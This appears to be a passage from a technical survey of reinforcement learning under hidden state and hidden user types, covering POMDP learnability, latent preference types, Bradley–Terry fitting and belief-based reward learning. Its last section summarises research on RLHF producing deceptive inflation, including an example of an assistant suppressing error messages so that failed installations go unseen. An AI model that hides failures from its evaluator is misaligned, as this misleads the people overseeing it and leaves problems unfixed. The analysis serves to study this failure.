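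Informative observations help here too. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, assume that for any two beliefs b and b′,

‖𝕆b − 𝕆b′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. For the clicks, γ is 0.2, the same as α. In general, the two constants differ by at most a factor that depends on the numbers of states and observations. Under this assumption the belief soon forgets where it started, so a policy that uses only a short window of recent history is nearly optimal. The planning time is at most

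H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

for some constant C. This is *quasipolynomial*, which is slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential. It is still far from practical for faint signals, since 1/γ⁴ is 625 for the clicks. Golowich and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. The same conjecture implies that it isn't enough for every pair of states to look different, as the three attitudes did.

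Their planning algorithm needs a known model. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), by the same researchers, gives an algorithm that also learns the model, again in quasipolynomial time. Because this algorithm doesn't use optimism, it avoids the search that makes OMLE slow.

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, that some rule can guess the hidden state from the current observation and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. Over roughly log(1/δ)/ρ steps, at least one guess is right with probability 1 − δ. The planner cannot identify which one, but it can track the probability that each recent guess was the most recent correct one. The exponent in the planning time then grows as 1/ρ. A computer can find the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the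 best γ is NP-hard.

Planning in the original lock is much easier than learning it. The lock's observations are useless until the end, but tossing a coin to guess between the two states gives the right answer half the time, so ρ = 1/2. Dobson and colleagues' result therefore guarantees quasipolynomial planning when the lock is known, but a learner that doesn't know the combination still needs exponentially many episodes to find it.

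### Paying to see the state

The assistant could ask the person whether they are still interested. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that can choose to measure the hidden state before each action. The measurement is always correct, but it may change what happens next. The paper's application is HeartSteps, a program that encourages people to be active by sending walking suggestions to their phones. HeartSteps can send a survey to find out how committed a person is, but too many surveys make people less engaged.

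Gao and colleagues prove that if the reward depends only on the visible part of the state, a problem with finitely many states and steps automatically satisfies the two-step weakly revealing condition with α = 1. For the lock, the reason is simple. After the action "ask", the answer is "interested" in one state and "not interested" in the other, so the matrix of answers is

| | Interested | Not interested |
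|---|---|---|
| Answer "interested" | 1 | 0 |
| Answer "not interested" | 0 | 1 |

and both its singular values are 1. Since one revealing action is enough for the multi-step condition, the option of asking makes the problem learnable from polynomially many episodes, even if the other actions reveal nothing. The value α = 1 is exact when the answer is the only random observation. Their proof also sets the relevant probabilities to 1 when there are other random observations, which would actually lower the constant in Liu and colleagues' norm. The measurement would still separate the current hidden states.

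Measuring also helps a learner that already knows the model. Suppose the person wants a short draft with probability 0.6 and a long one otherwise, and the reward is 1 for the right length and 0 for the wrong one. The assistant earns at most 0.6 on average without asking and 1 if it asks first, so asking gains 0.4. Gao and colleagues split the value of measuring into this immediate gain, which is never negative, and the delayed effect on later rewards. If the question irritates the person enough to reduce later rewards by 0.5, the assistant shouldn't ask.

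Once the assistant has learned a fixed preference, it can stop asking. But if the preferred length flips with probability 0.1 before each draft, an answer becomes less reliable with time. The assistant's best guess is right with probability 0.9 one draft after an answer and 0.82 two drafts after. If each question carries a penalty of 0.15 and the assistant considers only the next draft, it should ask before every second draft, even if it knows the transition rule exactly.

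Earlier models applied a fixed penalty for each measurement. In Krale, Simão and Jansen's *Act-Then-Measure* (2023), for example, the learner subtracts a known penalty c from its reward whenever it looks at the state. The HeartSteps learner has to learn the penalty from how measuring affects the user. Gao and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulations of 42 users, built from the data of real participants. When surveys did no harm, asking every day worked best and the selective algorithm came close. When surveys did harm, the selective algorithm did significantly better in some settings than either asking every day or never asking. In others, never asking was best, particularly where knowing the person's commitment hardly changed which action was best. The simulated users always reported their commitment accurately, so the results provide little evidence about how the algorithm handles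 unreliable answers.

### What a person's answer reveals

The proof for exact measurements extends to noisy answers if each answer is a fresh draw that depends only on the current state. The answer matrix then replaces the matrix of ones and zeros, and its smallest singular value gives α for the question "Are you still interested?" The last column shows how the factor 1/α² in the bounds changes.

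| How the person answers | α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Correctly 90% of the time | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Correctly 60% of the time | 0.2 | 25 |
| "Yes" 90% of the time if interested, 85% if not | 0.04 | 625 |
| "Yes" half the time in either case | 0 | Infinite |

Random mistakes are therefore tolerable. Golowich and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise. Its γ is 1/2 regardless of the number of states, and its α is also 1/2. Politeness is more harmful. The person in the fourth row says yes 90% of the time when they are interested, but nearly as often when they are not, so their answer reveals less than a click that has probability 0.6 with interest and 0.4 without it.

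Persistent mistakes make preferences harder to learn than random ones do. Suppose someone thinks they want a detailed report but would be happier with a short one. They will give the same wrong answer every time, so asking again doesn't help. The hidden state has to include both what they want and what they think they want, but their answer depends only on what they think they want. If nothing else the assistant observes depends on what they actually want, α for the enlarged state is zero.

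Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information*, show how much such gaps can slow learning. In their model, the state has several components, and the learner can look at some but not all of them at each step. They prove that in the worst case the learner still needs on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes, even if it asks about different components at different steps and combines the answers. For example, suppose a person is on board exactly when their opinions of the content and the tone are both good or both bad. If each opinion on its own is equally likely to be good or bad, and both change every round, an assistant that asks about one per round never learns whether the person is on board.

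Shi and colleagues identify two cases in which partial answers are enough for regret of order √T. In one, the learner also gets noisy information about the components it didn't ask about. In the other, the components change independently of each other and the learner is restricted in how it adapts its questions. The reward in their model depends only on a component the learner has asked about, so neither case covers a person whose satisfaction depends on something they can't report.

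Asking after the episode avoids interrupting the work. Shi and colleagues cite earlier results showing that learning becomes tractable if the learner finds out the full sequence of states afterward. In the lock, a person who rejected a report could say in which round they lost interest. The assistant would then know that every choice before that round was right, and it would again need at most 30 failures. The person would have to remember correctly, and a vague answer such as "somewhere in the middle" would help less.

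A person who always answered the opposite of the truth would be as informative as one who always answered correctly, since both matrices have α = 1. The assistant could work out from its visible rewards which answer went with which state. If the rewards were hidden too, it could not do this, which is one reason guarantees for POMDPs don't apply to learning what a person wants.

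## When each person has a fixed type that the learner cannot see

A person's taste often stays the same throughout a session and differs only between people, whereas the hidden state in the combination lock could change at every step. The readers who each see three drafts and leave have fixed tastes of this kind. Half of them prefer short drafts and half prefer long ones. As before, a reader likes a draft of the preferred length with probability 0.6 and one of the other length with probability 0.4.

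If the same reader returned for every session, their type would be another fixed parameter, and the assistant could collect its 65 clicks over any number of sessions. If each session has a new reader, the assistant can carry over only what it has learned about readers in general.

Knowing the types helps little when clicks are this noisy. An assistant that ignores types averages 1.5 likes per session. One that knows both types perfectly, and uses each click to choose the next draft, averages only 1.54. If it also knew the reader's type from the start, it would average 1.8. Nearly all of the gap between 1.5 and 1.8 remains because the sessions are too short for the assistant to work out which type the reader is. If the click probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the three averages would be 1.5, 2.14 and 2.7, and learning the types would be worthwhile.

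*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives the general form of this comparison. It shows that choosing between two responses after the user is known is never worse on average than choosing before.

### What averages hide

Overall, each length gets a like half the time, so the learner can identify the types only from correlations within a session. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use these correlations. A reward-mixing MDP is a latent MDP in which the types differ only in their rewards and share the same transition rule.

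If a reader sees two short drafts, both get likes with probability (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26. For one short and one long draft, the probability is 0.24. Readers with no preference would give 0.25 in both cases. Subtracting the product of the average like rates leaves this matrix:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Long | −0.01 | 0.01 |

This matrix equals qqᵀ, where q = (0.1, −0.1) is half the difference between the types. Adding q to the averages gives one type, 0.6 and 0.4, and subtracting it gives the other, 0.4 and 0.6. The vector (−0.1, 0.1) fits equally well and only swaps the names of the types.

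These correlations are weak because each is the product of two small deviations. Distinguishing this population from one with no preferences, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 2,300 sessions of three drafts of the same length, or about 6,800 clicks, compared with 65 for one returning reader. Halving the gap between the types multiplies the number of sessions needed by about 16, but the number of clicks needed from a returning reader by only about 4.

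In longer tasks, some pairs of situations never occur in the same episode, so the learner can't measure their correlation or recover the types completely. Kwon and colleagues prove that the learner can still find a good policy, because no policy meets those pairs in one episode. Their learner explores until it has enough data on the pairs it can reach. It then fits a model whose correlations match the data within the margin of error, and plans with that model. The number of episodes grows as S²A², the square of the number of state–action pairs, which is 400 for 20 pairs. They also prove that at least on the order of S²A²/ε² episodes are necessary.

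### More than two types

Correlations between two clicks may not be enough if the learner doesn't know how common each type is. Consider two populations that read only short drafts:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Half like a draft with probability 0.6, half with 0.4 | 80% like a draft with probability 0.45, 20% with 0.7 |
| One draft liked | 50% | 50% |
| Two drafts both liked | 26% | 26% |
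| Three drafts all liked | 14% | 14.15% |

No number of two-draft sessions can distinguish these populations. With three drafts per session, it takes about 75,000 sessions to distinguish them with a 5% chance of error.

With M types and one kind of draft, there are M like probabilities and M − 1 free shares to learn, or 2M − 1 unknowns. This is also the number of clicks whose joint behaviour matters in the general result of Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*. They prove that a learner can find an ε-optimal policy from about

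(SA)ᵈ/ε² episodes, with d = min(2M − 1, H),

multiplied by a polynomial in d, H and the number of possible reward values, itself raised to the power d. With 20 state–action pairs, (SA)ᵈ is 8,000 for two types, 3.2 million for three and 1.3 billion for four.

The exponent is smaller in two special cases. If there are two types and the learner knows they are equally common, that rules out the 80–20 population, and the third-order correlations follow from the first- and second-order ones. The bound then grows as (SA)²/ε², which improves on the 1/ε⁴ of the 2021 algorithm. If a person's type determines every reward exactly, the exponent grows only as log M. The 2022 paper proves that in general the exponent must grow at least as fast as √M, so the amount of data needed cannot be polynomial in the number of types for any method.

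Types may also differ in how the task unfolds. A reader who wants detail may answer a short draft with a follow-up question, where another would close the window. For latent MDPs of this general kind, Kwon and colleagues had already proved that the worst case takes on the order of

(SA/M)ᴹ/ε² episodes.

The hard example is a combination lock spread across types. Only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, where M is the number of types, and only one type gives it. The learner learns nothing from a wrong sequence. With 50 state–action pairs and five types, (SA/M)ᴹ is 100,000. The bound is exponential in the number of types, but it left open whether a learner could avoid a bound that is also exponential in the length of the episode.

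Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*, proved that it can when the number of types is fixed and H > 2M. The POMDP guarantees don't cover this problem, because each visible state corresponds to M hidden ones and the learner doesn't know in advance which actions would reveal the type. Like OMLE, their learner keeps every model that fits the data, but it then looks for a policy about which two of these models disagree. It adds this policy to a stock, then runs combinations of stocked policies, switching between them at up to 2M − 1 points in an episode. Without logarithms and some smaller factors, the number of episodes in their bound is

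(M⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷)^(2M−1)/ε².

For two types, two states, two actions and five steps, the numerator is about 2 × 10²⁷. The theorem establishes how the difficulty scales with H, but it doesn't help us estimate how many sessions a real assistant needs.

### Sessions long enough to recognise someone

As with the combination lock, the assistant needs far fewer interactions to learn if it finds out the hidden part afterwards, which here is the reader's type. Kwon and colleagues prove that learning regret is then at most of order HS√(MAN), where N is the total number of actions taken. This bound holds however similar the types are.

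If nobody reveals the type, the assistant has to infer it from the session. Types are *δ-separated* if, for every state and action, any two types' distributions of what happens next differ by at least δ in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). In the running example, δ = 0.2 if the click counts as part of what happens next. Kwon and colleagues obtained the same regret bound for separated types, but only with a good initial model and sessions whose length grew as 1/δ⁴. In their simulations with seven types, a learner that started from a good model did as well as one that was told the types afterwards, but a learner that started from a random model settled on a poor policy.

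Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, removed the need for a good initial model and found almost exactly how long the sessions must be. The threshold is of order

log(M/ε)/δ².

If sessions are shorter than a constant times this length, no algorithm can solve every δ-separated problem from polynomially many episodes. With slightly longer sessions, an optimistic maximum-likelihood method needs about M²S⁴A²H⁴/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

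The reason for the threshold is that a session of this length identifies the person. If the learner knows the types and picks the likeliest one after seeing W states, it is wrong with probability at most

M · exp(−δ²(W − 1)/2).

For two types and a 5% chance of error, this gives about 185 drafts, roughly three times the 65 from the direct calculation. For 1,000 types it gives about 500. The learner can therefore cope with many types if every interaction helps to tell them apart.

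δ-separation is a strong requirement. It fails if, for example, the assistant sometimes writes thank-you notes and everyone reacts to them in the same way. Chen and colleagues also prove guarantees under a weaker condition, that the types become distinguishable over a whole session whichever policy the assistant follows. They weaken this further by requiring it only of an optimal policy, but then the assistant must know in advance another policy that reveals the types well.

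Sessions need to be long enough for the learner to work out the person's type and then learn how people of that type behave. Chen and colleagues show that if N steps always reveal the type with certainty, sessions of 2N steps allow learning from polynomially many episodes, but noticeably shorter ones may not. For sessions of 2N − n steps, with n up to N, their lower bound on the number of episodes is of order A^(n−1), where A is the number of options per step. With N = 10 and four options per step, sessions of 10 steps can require on the order of 4⁹, or about 260,000, episodes.

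### One answer from each person

RLHF datasets may not record which answers came from the same person. The learner then cannot look for correlations among one person's answers, and a group of people with opposite tastes can look exactly like a group of people who are indifferent.

Suppose half of all people give short, medium and long drafts rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring short to medium is 0.88 in the first group and 0.12 in the second. Averaged over everyone, the probability is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 for the other two pairs. Because σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1, any population in which each taste is balanced by an equally common opposite taste splits evenly on every pair, however strong the tastes are.

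Asking people for their favourite of the three drafts distinguishes this population from an indifferent one. If each person chooses with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward, 44% pick short, 12% pick medium and 44% pick long, whereas indifferent people would pick each a third of the time. A few dozen answers are enough to detect the difference, but no number of anonymous pairwise answers would be.

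Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that feedback on three options is necessary when the groups are unobserved. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises the obstacle: signals from different groups are mixed, and pairwise answers can't separate them without additional structure. Knowing which answers came from the same person provides some of that structure. In the example, someone who compares short with medium twice gives the same answer 79% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent person.

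Three options are not always enough to identify the groups' tastes. With three drafts and two groups of unknown size and unrelated tastes, the learner must estimate five unknowns: two reward differences in each group and one group's share of the population. The pooled favourites give only two independent numbers, and complete rankings of the three drafts give five, which only matches the number of unknowns. To identify more groups, the learner needs larger sets of drafts, or known features that link the rewards of many drafts.

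An even split may also have nothing to do with types. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that disagreement can come from lasting differences between people, from people who have no preference but must choose, or from both. A "no preference" button would help separate these explanations, since people with strong but opposite tastes would seldom press it.

### What a learner finds when it ignores the types

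*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a person's type. If the learner ignores type and fits a single reward to everyone's answers, it does not learn the average reward across people.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood predicts exactly as many wins for each draft as the data contain. So if every pair appears equally often, drafts that win more often receive higher fitted rewards. Ranking options by their average win rate is a voting rule called the *Borda count*. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO's policy follows the Borda count and that similar conclusions apply to RLHF with a fitted reward.

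Win rates depend strongly on which option people prefer, but only weakly on how much they prefer it. Suppose 60% of people give a short draft a reward 2 higher than a long one, and 40% give a long draft a reward 10 higher than a short one. Short drafts win 53% of comparisons, so the learner infers that their reward is 0.11 higher, but the average reward is 2.8 higher for long drafts. A better learning method wouldn't help, because a population in which everybody prefers short drafts by 0.11 would give the same answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that anonymous preferences do not determine the average reward in general, and credits the observation to earlier work, including that of Siththaranjan and colleagues.

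The result can also depend on drafts that are nobody's first choice. Suppose 55% of people rank short above medium above long, 45% rank medium above long above short, and no one makes mistakes. If the data compare only short with medium, short wins 55% of the time. If all three pairs are compared equally often, short still wins 55% of its comparisons, but medium wins 72.5% because everyone prefers it to long, so the learner favours medium. With other mixtures of people, the pooled majorities can form a cycle that no reward function represents, even though each person has a reward function.

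Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of rewards for each option instead of a single number. Developers can take a wide distribution as a possible sign that something is hidden, and a cautious learner can avoid options that some people may strongly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when these estimates are accurate, which matters because the population with opposite tastes gives the same pairwise answers as people who don't care.

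### Learning what people have in common

Sorting people into types assumes that everyone within a type wants exactly the same thing. A looser assumption is that people weigh the same few considerations differently. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a model of this kind, introduced by Bose and colleagues in 2025, in which person u's reward for response y to request x is

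r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u.

Here e(x, y) is a list of d features from a pretrained reward model. The matrix V combines them into K directions that everyone shares, such as brevity or formality, and w_u contains person u's K weights on these directions. Answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Once V is known, learning a new person's reward is the problem that Zhu and colleagues analysed, with K parameters in place of d. Their large-sample formula gives about 4K/E² comparisons for a typical error of E in predicted reward differences, if the drafts in each pair have similar rewards. For E = 0.5 and K = 5, that is 80 comparisons, which also have to cover all five directions. Fitting d = 4,096 weights separately for each person would take about 65,000. Reducing E to 0.1 takes 2,000 comparisons even with K = 5, so a shared structure makes rough personalisation practical but not precise measurement.

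The learner must first find V from other people's answers, and even a large number of people is not enough if their preferences are too similar. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) derives a condition on user diversity that determines when a shared structure can be learned well enough to keep regret bounded. Suppose everyone so far has valued brevity and tables in the same proportion. The learner can't separate the two preferences, however many similar people answer, so it would misjudge a newcomer who likes brevity but dislikes tables. The condition covers only differences that affect decisions, so the learner doesn't need to learn about those that would never change what it recommends.

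If people's tastes don't quite fit K shared directions, the model also has an error that more data can't remove. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) analyzes a related method that restricts how a shared model may differ from its starting point. The method needs far fewer samples than adjusting every parameter, but its error bound includes a bias equal to the fourth root of the average amount that the restriction leaves out. If that amount is 0.0001, the bound allows a bias of 0.1.

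Well-chosen questions can further reduce the number of answers needed from a newcomer. If there are eight equally common types and each answer rules out half of those remaining, three reliable answers identify the type. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares two ways of learning which questions to ask. A reinforcement learner that gets one score at the end of each conversation must find good sequences of questions by trial and error. With 20 possible questions and time for five, there are about 1.9 million ordered sequences. A learner that models how people's preferences go together can instead learn from every answer, because someone who wants short reports may also tend to want short emails. According to the paper's analysis, the difference comes from the form of the feedback, so practising on unlimited simulated users would not remove it.

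## When the state of the world is hidden from the learner or from the evaluator

A person may want short drafts on a phone and long ones at a desk, but the writing assistant can't detect whether they are on the phone or at the desk. In other cases, the evaluator has less information than the assistant. For example, a person rating an assistant that installs software may see only a log of what it did.

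### Learning a reward from beliefs

Suppose the person uses each device half the time. An assistant that ignores the device will find that short and long drafts do equally well, and conclude that the person has no preference. Zolnouri and Cayci avoid this by basing the reward on the belief about the hidden state. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a POMDP to recorded observations and actions, such as the person's messages and the drafts sent in reply.
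2. Use the fitted POMDP to compute the belief at every step of each trajectory that people compared.
3. Average the reward's features over the belief at each step, add them up over the trajectory, and subtract one trajectory's total from the other's.
4. Fit Bradley–Terry weights to these differences by maximum likelihood.

In the example, let a draft have reward θ if its length suits the device and −θ if it doesn't. Suppose the assistant's observations make a phone 90% likely. The expected reward is then 0.9θ − 0.1θ = 0.8θ for a short draft and −0.8θ for a long one, a difference of 1.6θ. If θ = 1, the person should pick the short draft 83% of the time under the model, and from enough such choices the assistant can recover θ = 1. But if the probability of a phone is 70% in its fitted POMDP, the assistant calculates a difference of only 0.8θ, so θ = 2 fits best, and more comparisons make it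 more certain of this wrong value.

The response model also assumes that people choose by expected reward, using the correct belief given the assistant's observations. But a user holding a phone knows it's a phone. If users choose based on the device they actually have, they pick the short draft 80% of the time in situations like this one, and the assistant infers θ = 0.88 even when its beliefs are correct given its observations. If the true θ is 5, it infers 1.4. The model therefore suits an outside reviewer who reads the same record as the assistant better than it suits the user.

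### What more comparisons can't fix

The main theorem bounds the error in the fitted weights by a sum of three terms. Without logarithms and some smaller factors, they are

√d / (γ√N) + HBε / (γ√ζ) + R√ζ.

Here γ is the curvature constant from the Bradley–Terry bound, and B and R bound the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. The average belief error along a trajectory, measured in total variation, is ε, and ζ is the amount added to the data covariance in every direction.

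The first term comes from noise in people's answers, which averages out as N grows. The second comes from features computed with wrong beliefs, and it doesn't average out because the same faulty POMDP distorts every comparison. The third comes from adding ζ, which the proof needs because wrong features also distort the covariance. Zolnouri and Cayci set ζ roughly proportional to H²B²ε, so that the last two terms both shrink as √ε. Halving them requires beliefs four times as accurate. After on the order of 1/ε comparisons, the first term is about as small as the other two, and further comparisons add little.

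Zolnouri and Cayci tested the reward-fitting stage without estimating a POMDP or updating beliefs. They generated comparisons of 10-step trajectories with 20 hidden states, five actions and five reward features, and distorted the features to match belief errors between 0.05 and 0.30. Over 100 trials per setting, the median error fell as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 50,000, and it was generally higher for larger belief errors.

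The errors also stayed below the theoretical bound, but this is weak evidence for the bound. HB and R were both 1 in these simulations, so with a belief error of 0.05, the bound's second and third terms add up to about 8 even with unlimited comparisons. The limits on features and weights already rule out any error above about 4.4. The bound becomes informative only when the belief error is below about 1%.

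Certifying such a small belief error is difficult. If the POMDP is exactly right, so are the beliefs, but the high-probability bound on ε still leaves

log(2N/δ) / (H(1 − q)) · (4/3 + 2q/(1 − q)),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and q is a number below 1 that limits how belief errors carry over from step to step. For q = 0.5, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 71/H. With 10 steps it is 7, although total variation can't exceed 1, and bringing it below 1% takes about 7,000 steps. Trajectories that long would make γ exponentially small unless the reward per step shrank in proportion.

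The expression grows with N because the bound must hold for all 2N trajectories at once. At a fixed length, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward error approaches zero, even with a perfect POMDP and unlimited comparisons. This is a weakness of the proof, because exact beliefs give exact features, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry bound then applies. The separate bound on the expected belief error does fall to zero as the POMDP improves.

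### When belief errors fade

A faulty POMDP adds a new error to the belief at every step, so the total stays small only if old errors fade. Whether they do depends on two overlaps. For two hidden states and the same action, add up the smaller of the two probabilities of each next state. The lowest such total over all pairs and actions is κ_P. The same calculation for the observations in two hidden states gives κ_Φ. The *filter contraction number* is

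q = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ).

On average, the belief error after a step is at most q times the error before it, plus a new error c proportional to the errors in the POMDP's parameters. If q is below 1, the expected error never exceeds c/(1 − q).

Suppose a like has probability 0.6 in one hidden state and 0.4 in the other. The overlap is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so q = 1.6(1 − κ_P). If the state flips with probability p ≤ 1/2 before each draft, then κ_P = 2p, and q is below 1 only if p is above 0.1875. The error can grow to 2.8 times c at p = 0.3 and to 25 times c at p = 0.2.

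If a hidden state never changes, κ_P = 0 and q is at least 1 whatever the observations are. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a fixed preference, even though that is the easiest kind to learn. It also doesn't cover a preference that flips with probability 0.1, for which q = 1.28.

This condition is almost the reverse of the weakly revealing condition, which requires hidden states to produce distinct observations but not to change. For two states and a click, the two compare as follows:

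| Probability of a like in each state | Revealing constant α | κ_Φ | Flip probability needed for q < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Above 0.353 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Above 0.1875 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Above 0.028 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Above 0 |

More informative clicks make the contraction condition harder to meet, because the proof allows for the worst effect each click could have on an existing error. When the click probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, the condition is easy to meet, but the assistant learns nothing from the clicks.

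When the POMDP is wrong, an unchanging state can let the assistant become nearly certain of something false. Suppose people who prefer short drafts like them 60% of the time, and everyone else likes them 50% of the time. The assistant has the right rate for everyone else but thinks the rate for people who prefer short drafts is 80%. When it meets someone who prefers short drafts, each reaction to a draft lowers the log-odds of the correct type by 0.08 on average, because a 50% rate fits this person's reactions better than an 80% rate does. After 100 drafts, the assistant typically gives odds of several thousand to one against the truth. If tastes changed from time to time, old evidence would count for less and the belief could not become so extreme.

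But many errors are harmless. If the true figures are 60% and 40% and the assistant uses 65% and 35%, its belief still settles on the correct type. Zolnouri and Cayci describe their condition as sufficient, not necessary. They build on a 2020 theorem by McDonald and Yüksel about beliefs that start out wrong but are updated using a correct POMDP. In that case, (1 − κ_P)(2 − κ_Φ) < 1 is enough, and a preference that flips with probability 0.1 meets this condition because the left side is 0.96. Zolnouri and Cayci's condition is stronger because it allows for new errors at every step.

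The paper's numerical example has four hidden states, κ_P = 0.71 and κ_Φ = 0.32, which gives q = 0.88. Each state persists to the next step with probability at most 0.31. States that change this quickly might describe a passing mood, but hardly a person's choice of device or goals for a project.

Simulations with 20 hidden states, 10 actions and 25 steps compared belief updates under the true POMDP and a distorted one, using the same histories. The difference between the two beliefs rose at first and then levelled off. It was larger for higher q and grew roughly in proportion to the distortion, as the theorem predicts.

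### Estimating the POMDP

Zolnouri and Cayci estimate the POMDP with *expectation–maximisation* (EM), a standard method for data with missing parts. The learner starts with a rough POMDP and uses it to calculate how likely each hidden state was at each step, given the whole trajectory. If phone use was 70% likely at some step, that step counts as 0.7 of an observation of phone use and 0.3 of desk use. The learner then adjusts the POMDP to fit these weighted data better, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats.

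In their version, each adjustment is a single gradient step. The learner uses a separate pilot sample to estimate once how precisely the data determine each parameter, and scales every step by that estimate. With unlimited data, every round shrinks the error by at least a constant factor. With finite data, the parameter estimates approach a region around the true values whose size depends on the noise in the gradient. Both results require a starting point near the true values and observations that identify the parameters. Uninformative clicks satisfy the contraction condition but don't identify the parameters.

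The starting point matters because EM can converge to a wrong answer. Zolnouri and Cayci suggest using other statistical methods to find a good one, but don't include that step in their analysis.

The experiments tested EM on five POMDPs with 25 hidden states, 25 observations and 15 actions, chosen because they passed numerical checks of the theorem's conditions. All five had q close to 0.5. Each run used 25,000 pilot trajectories and 80,000 more for estimation, all 200 steps long. After 20 rounds, the median error had fallen to 42% of its starting value, compared with 29% when EM used a close approximation to unlimited data.

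That is 16 million steps of interaction, not counting the pilot sample, to remove a little over half of an error that was already small enough for the theory to apply. Nobody could collect this much data from one person. A learner could pool data from many people if they share the same POMDP, and use the comparisons only for learning the reward. The experiments tested belief updates, EM and reward fitting separately, so they don't show how well the whole method works when errors from each stage carry over to the next.

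### When the evaluator can't see what happened

In *When Your AI Deceives You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the reverse case, in which the learner sees the true state but the person giving feedback sees only observations and judges what they believe happened.

A *belief matrix* **B** represents the person's beliefs. It has a row for each sequence of observations that the person might see and a column for each sequence of states that might have occurred. Each entry is the probability that the person gives to those states after seeing those observations, so every row adds up to 1. If G lists the true return of each state sequence, then **B**G lists the return that the person expects after seeing each observation sequence. The person's choice between two observation sequences follows the Bradley–Terry model, with these expected returns in place of the true ones.

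In one example, an assistant installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. By default, the log records an attempt at NumPy only if it fails, so a successful installation leaves the same log as stopping after Python. Let h be the probability the person assigns to a successful installation when they see this silent log. The row of **B** for the silent log then has h in the column for "installed NumPy", 1 − h in the column for "stopped", and zeros elsewhere.

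Stopping after Python has a value of 0, installing NumPy adds 5, and a failed attempt costs 1. The assistant can also request a detailed log that proves success, but the person finds it tedious, which costs, say, 1. If attempts succeed half the time, the best policy is to install NumPy quietly:

| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value if h = 0.4 | Apparent value if h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
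| Stops after Python | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tries to install NumPy quietly | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tries to install NumPy with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Ordinary RLHF assumes the person sees everything, so it fits the apparent values. Even with unlimited comparisons, it trains an assistant to stop after Python if h is above 0.3 and to produce detailed logs if h is below 0.3. It never chooses the best policy, because the person can see a failure but can't tell a quiet success from stopping. Methods that need fewer comparisons would still reach the wrong policy, just sooner.

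### Looking good at the expense of doing well

Lang and colleagues use this kind of example to define two failures. The *overestimation error* of a trajectory is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the same in the other direction. They compare a policy with a reference policy, which here is the best one:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it appears at least as good.
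- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but its true value is also lower.

Stopping after Python when h = 0.4 is deceptive inflation because it appears to be worth 2 but is worth 0, whereas quiet installation is never overestimated. Detailed logging when h = 0.2 is overjustification because it removes an average underestimate of 2 but lowers the true value by 0.5.

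Lang and colleagues prove that when the person's observations follow deterministically from the states, any policy that is optimal for ordinary RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of these failures. The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value equals its true value plus its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The RLHF policy has a lower true value than the best policy but an apparent value at least as high, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy.

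These definitions don't require any intention to deceive. An assistant that stops after Python has done nothing to the log, and the person misleads themselves by hoping for the best. Another example is closer to deception in the everyday sense. An assistant installing graphics software can suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves the same log as never having tried. A visible failure is worth 5 less than not trying. A hidden one is worth 5 + r less, because people can't promptly fix a problem they don't know about. If the person suspects a hidden failure with probability s, the log appears to be worth s(5 + r) less than not trying, so hiding failures pays whenever

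s < 5 / (5 + r).

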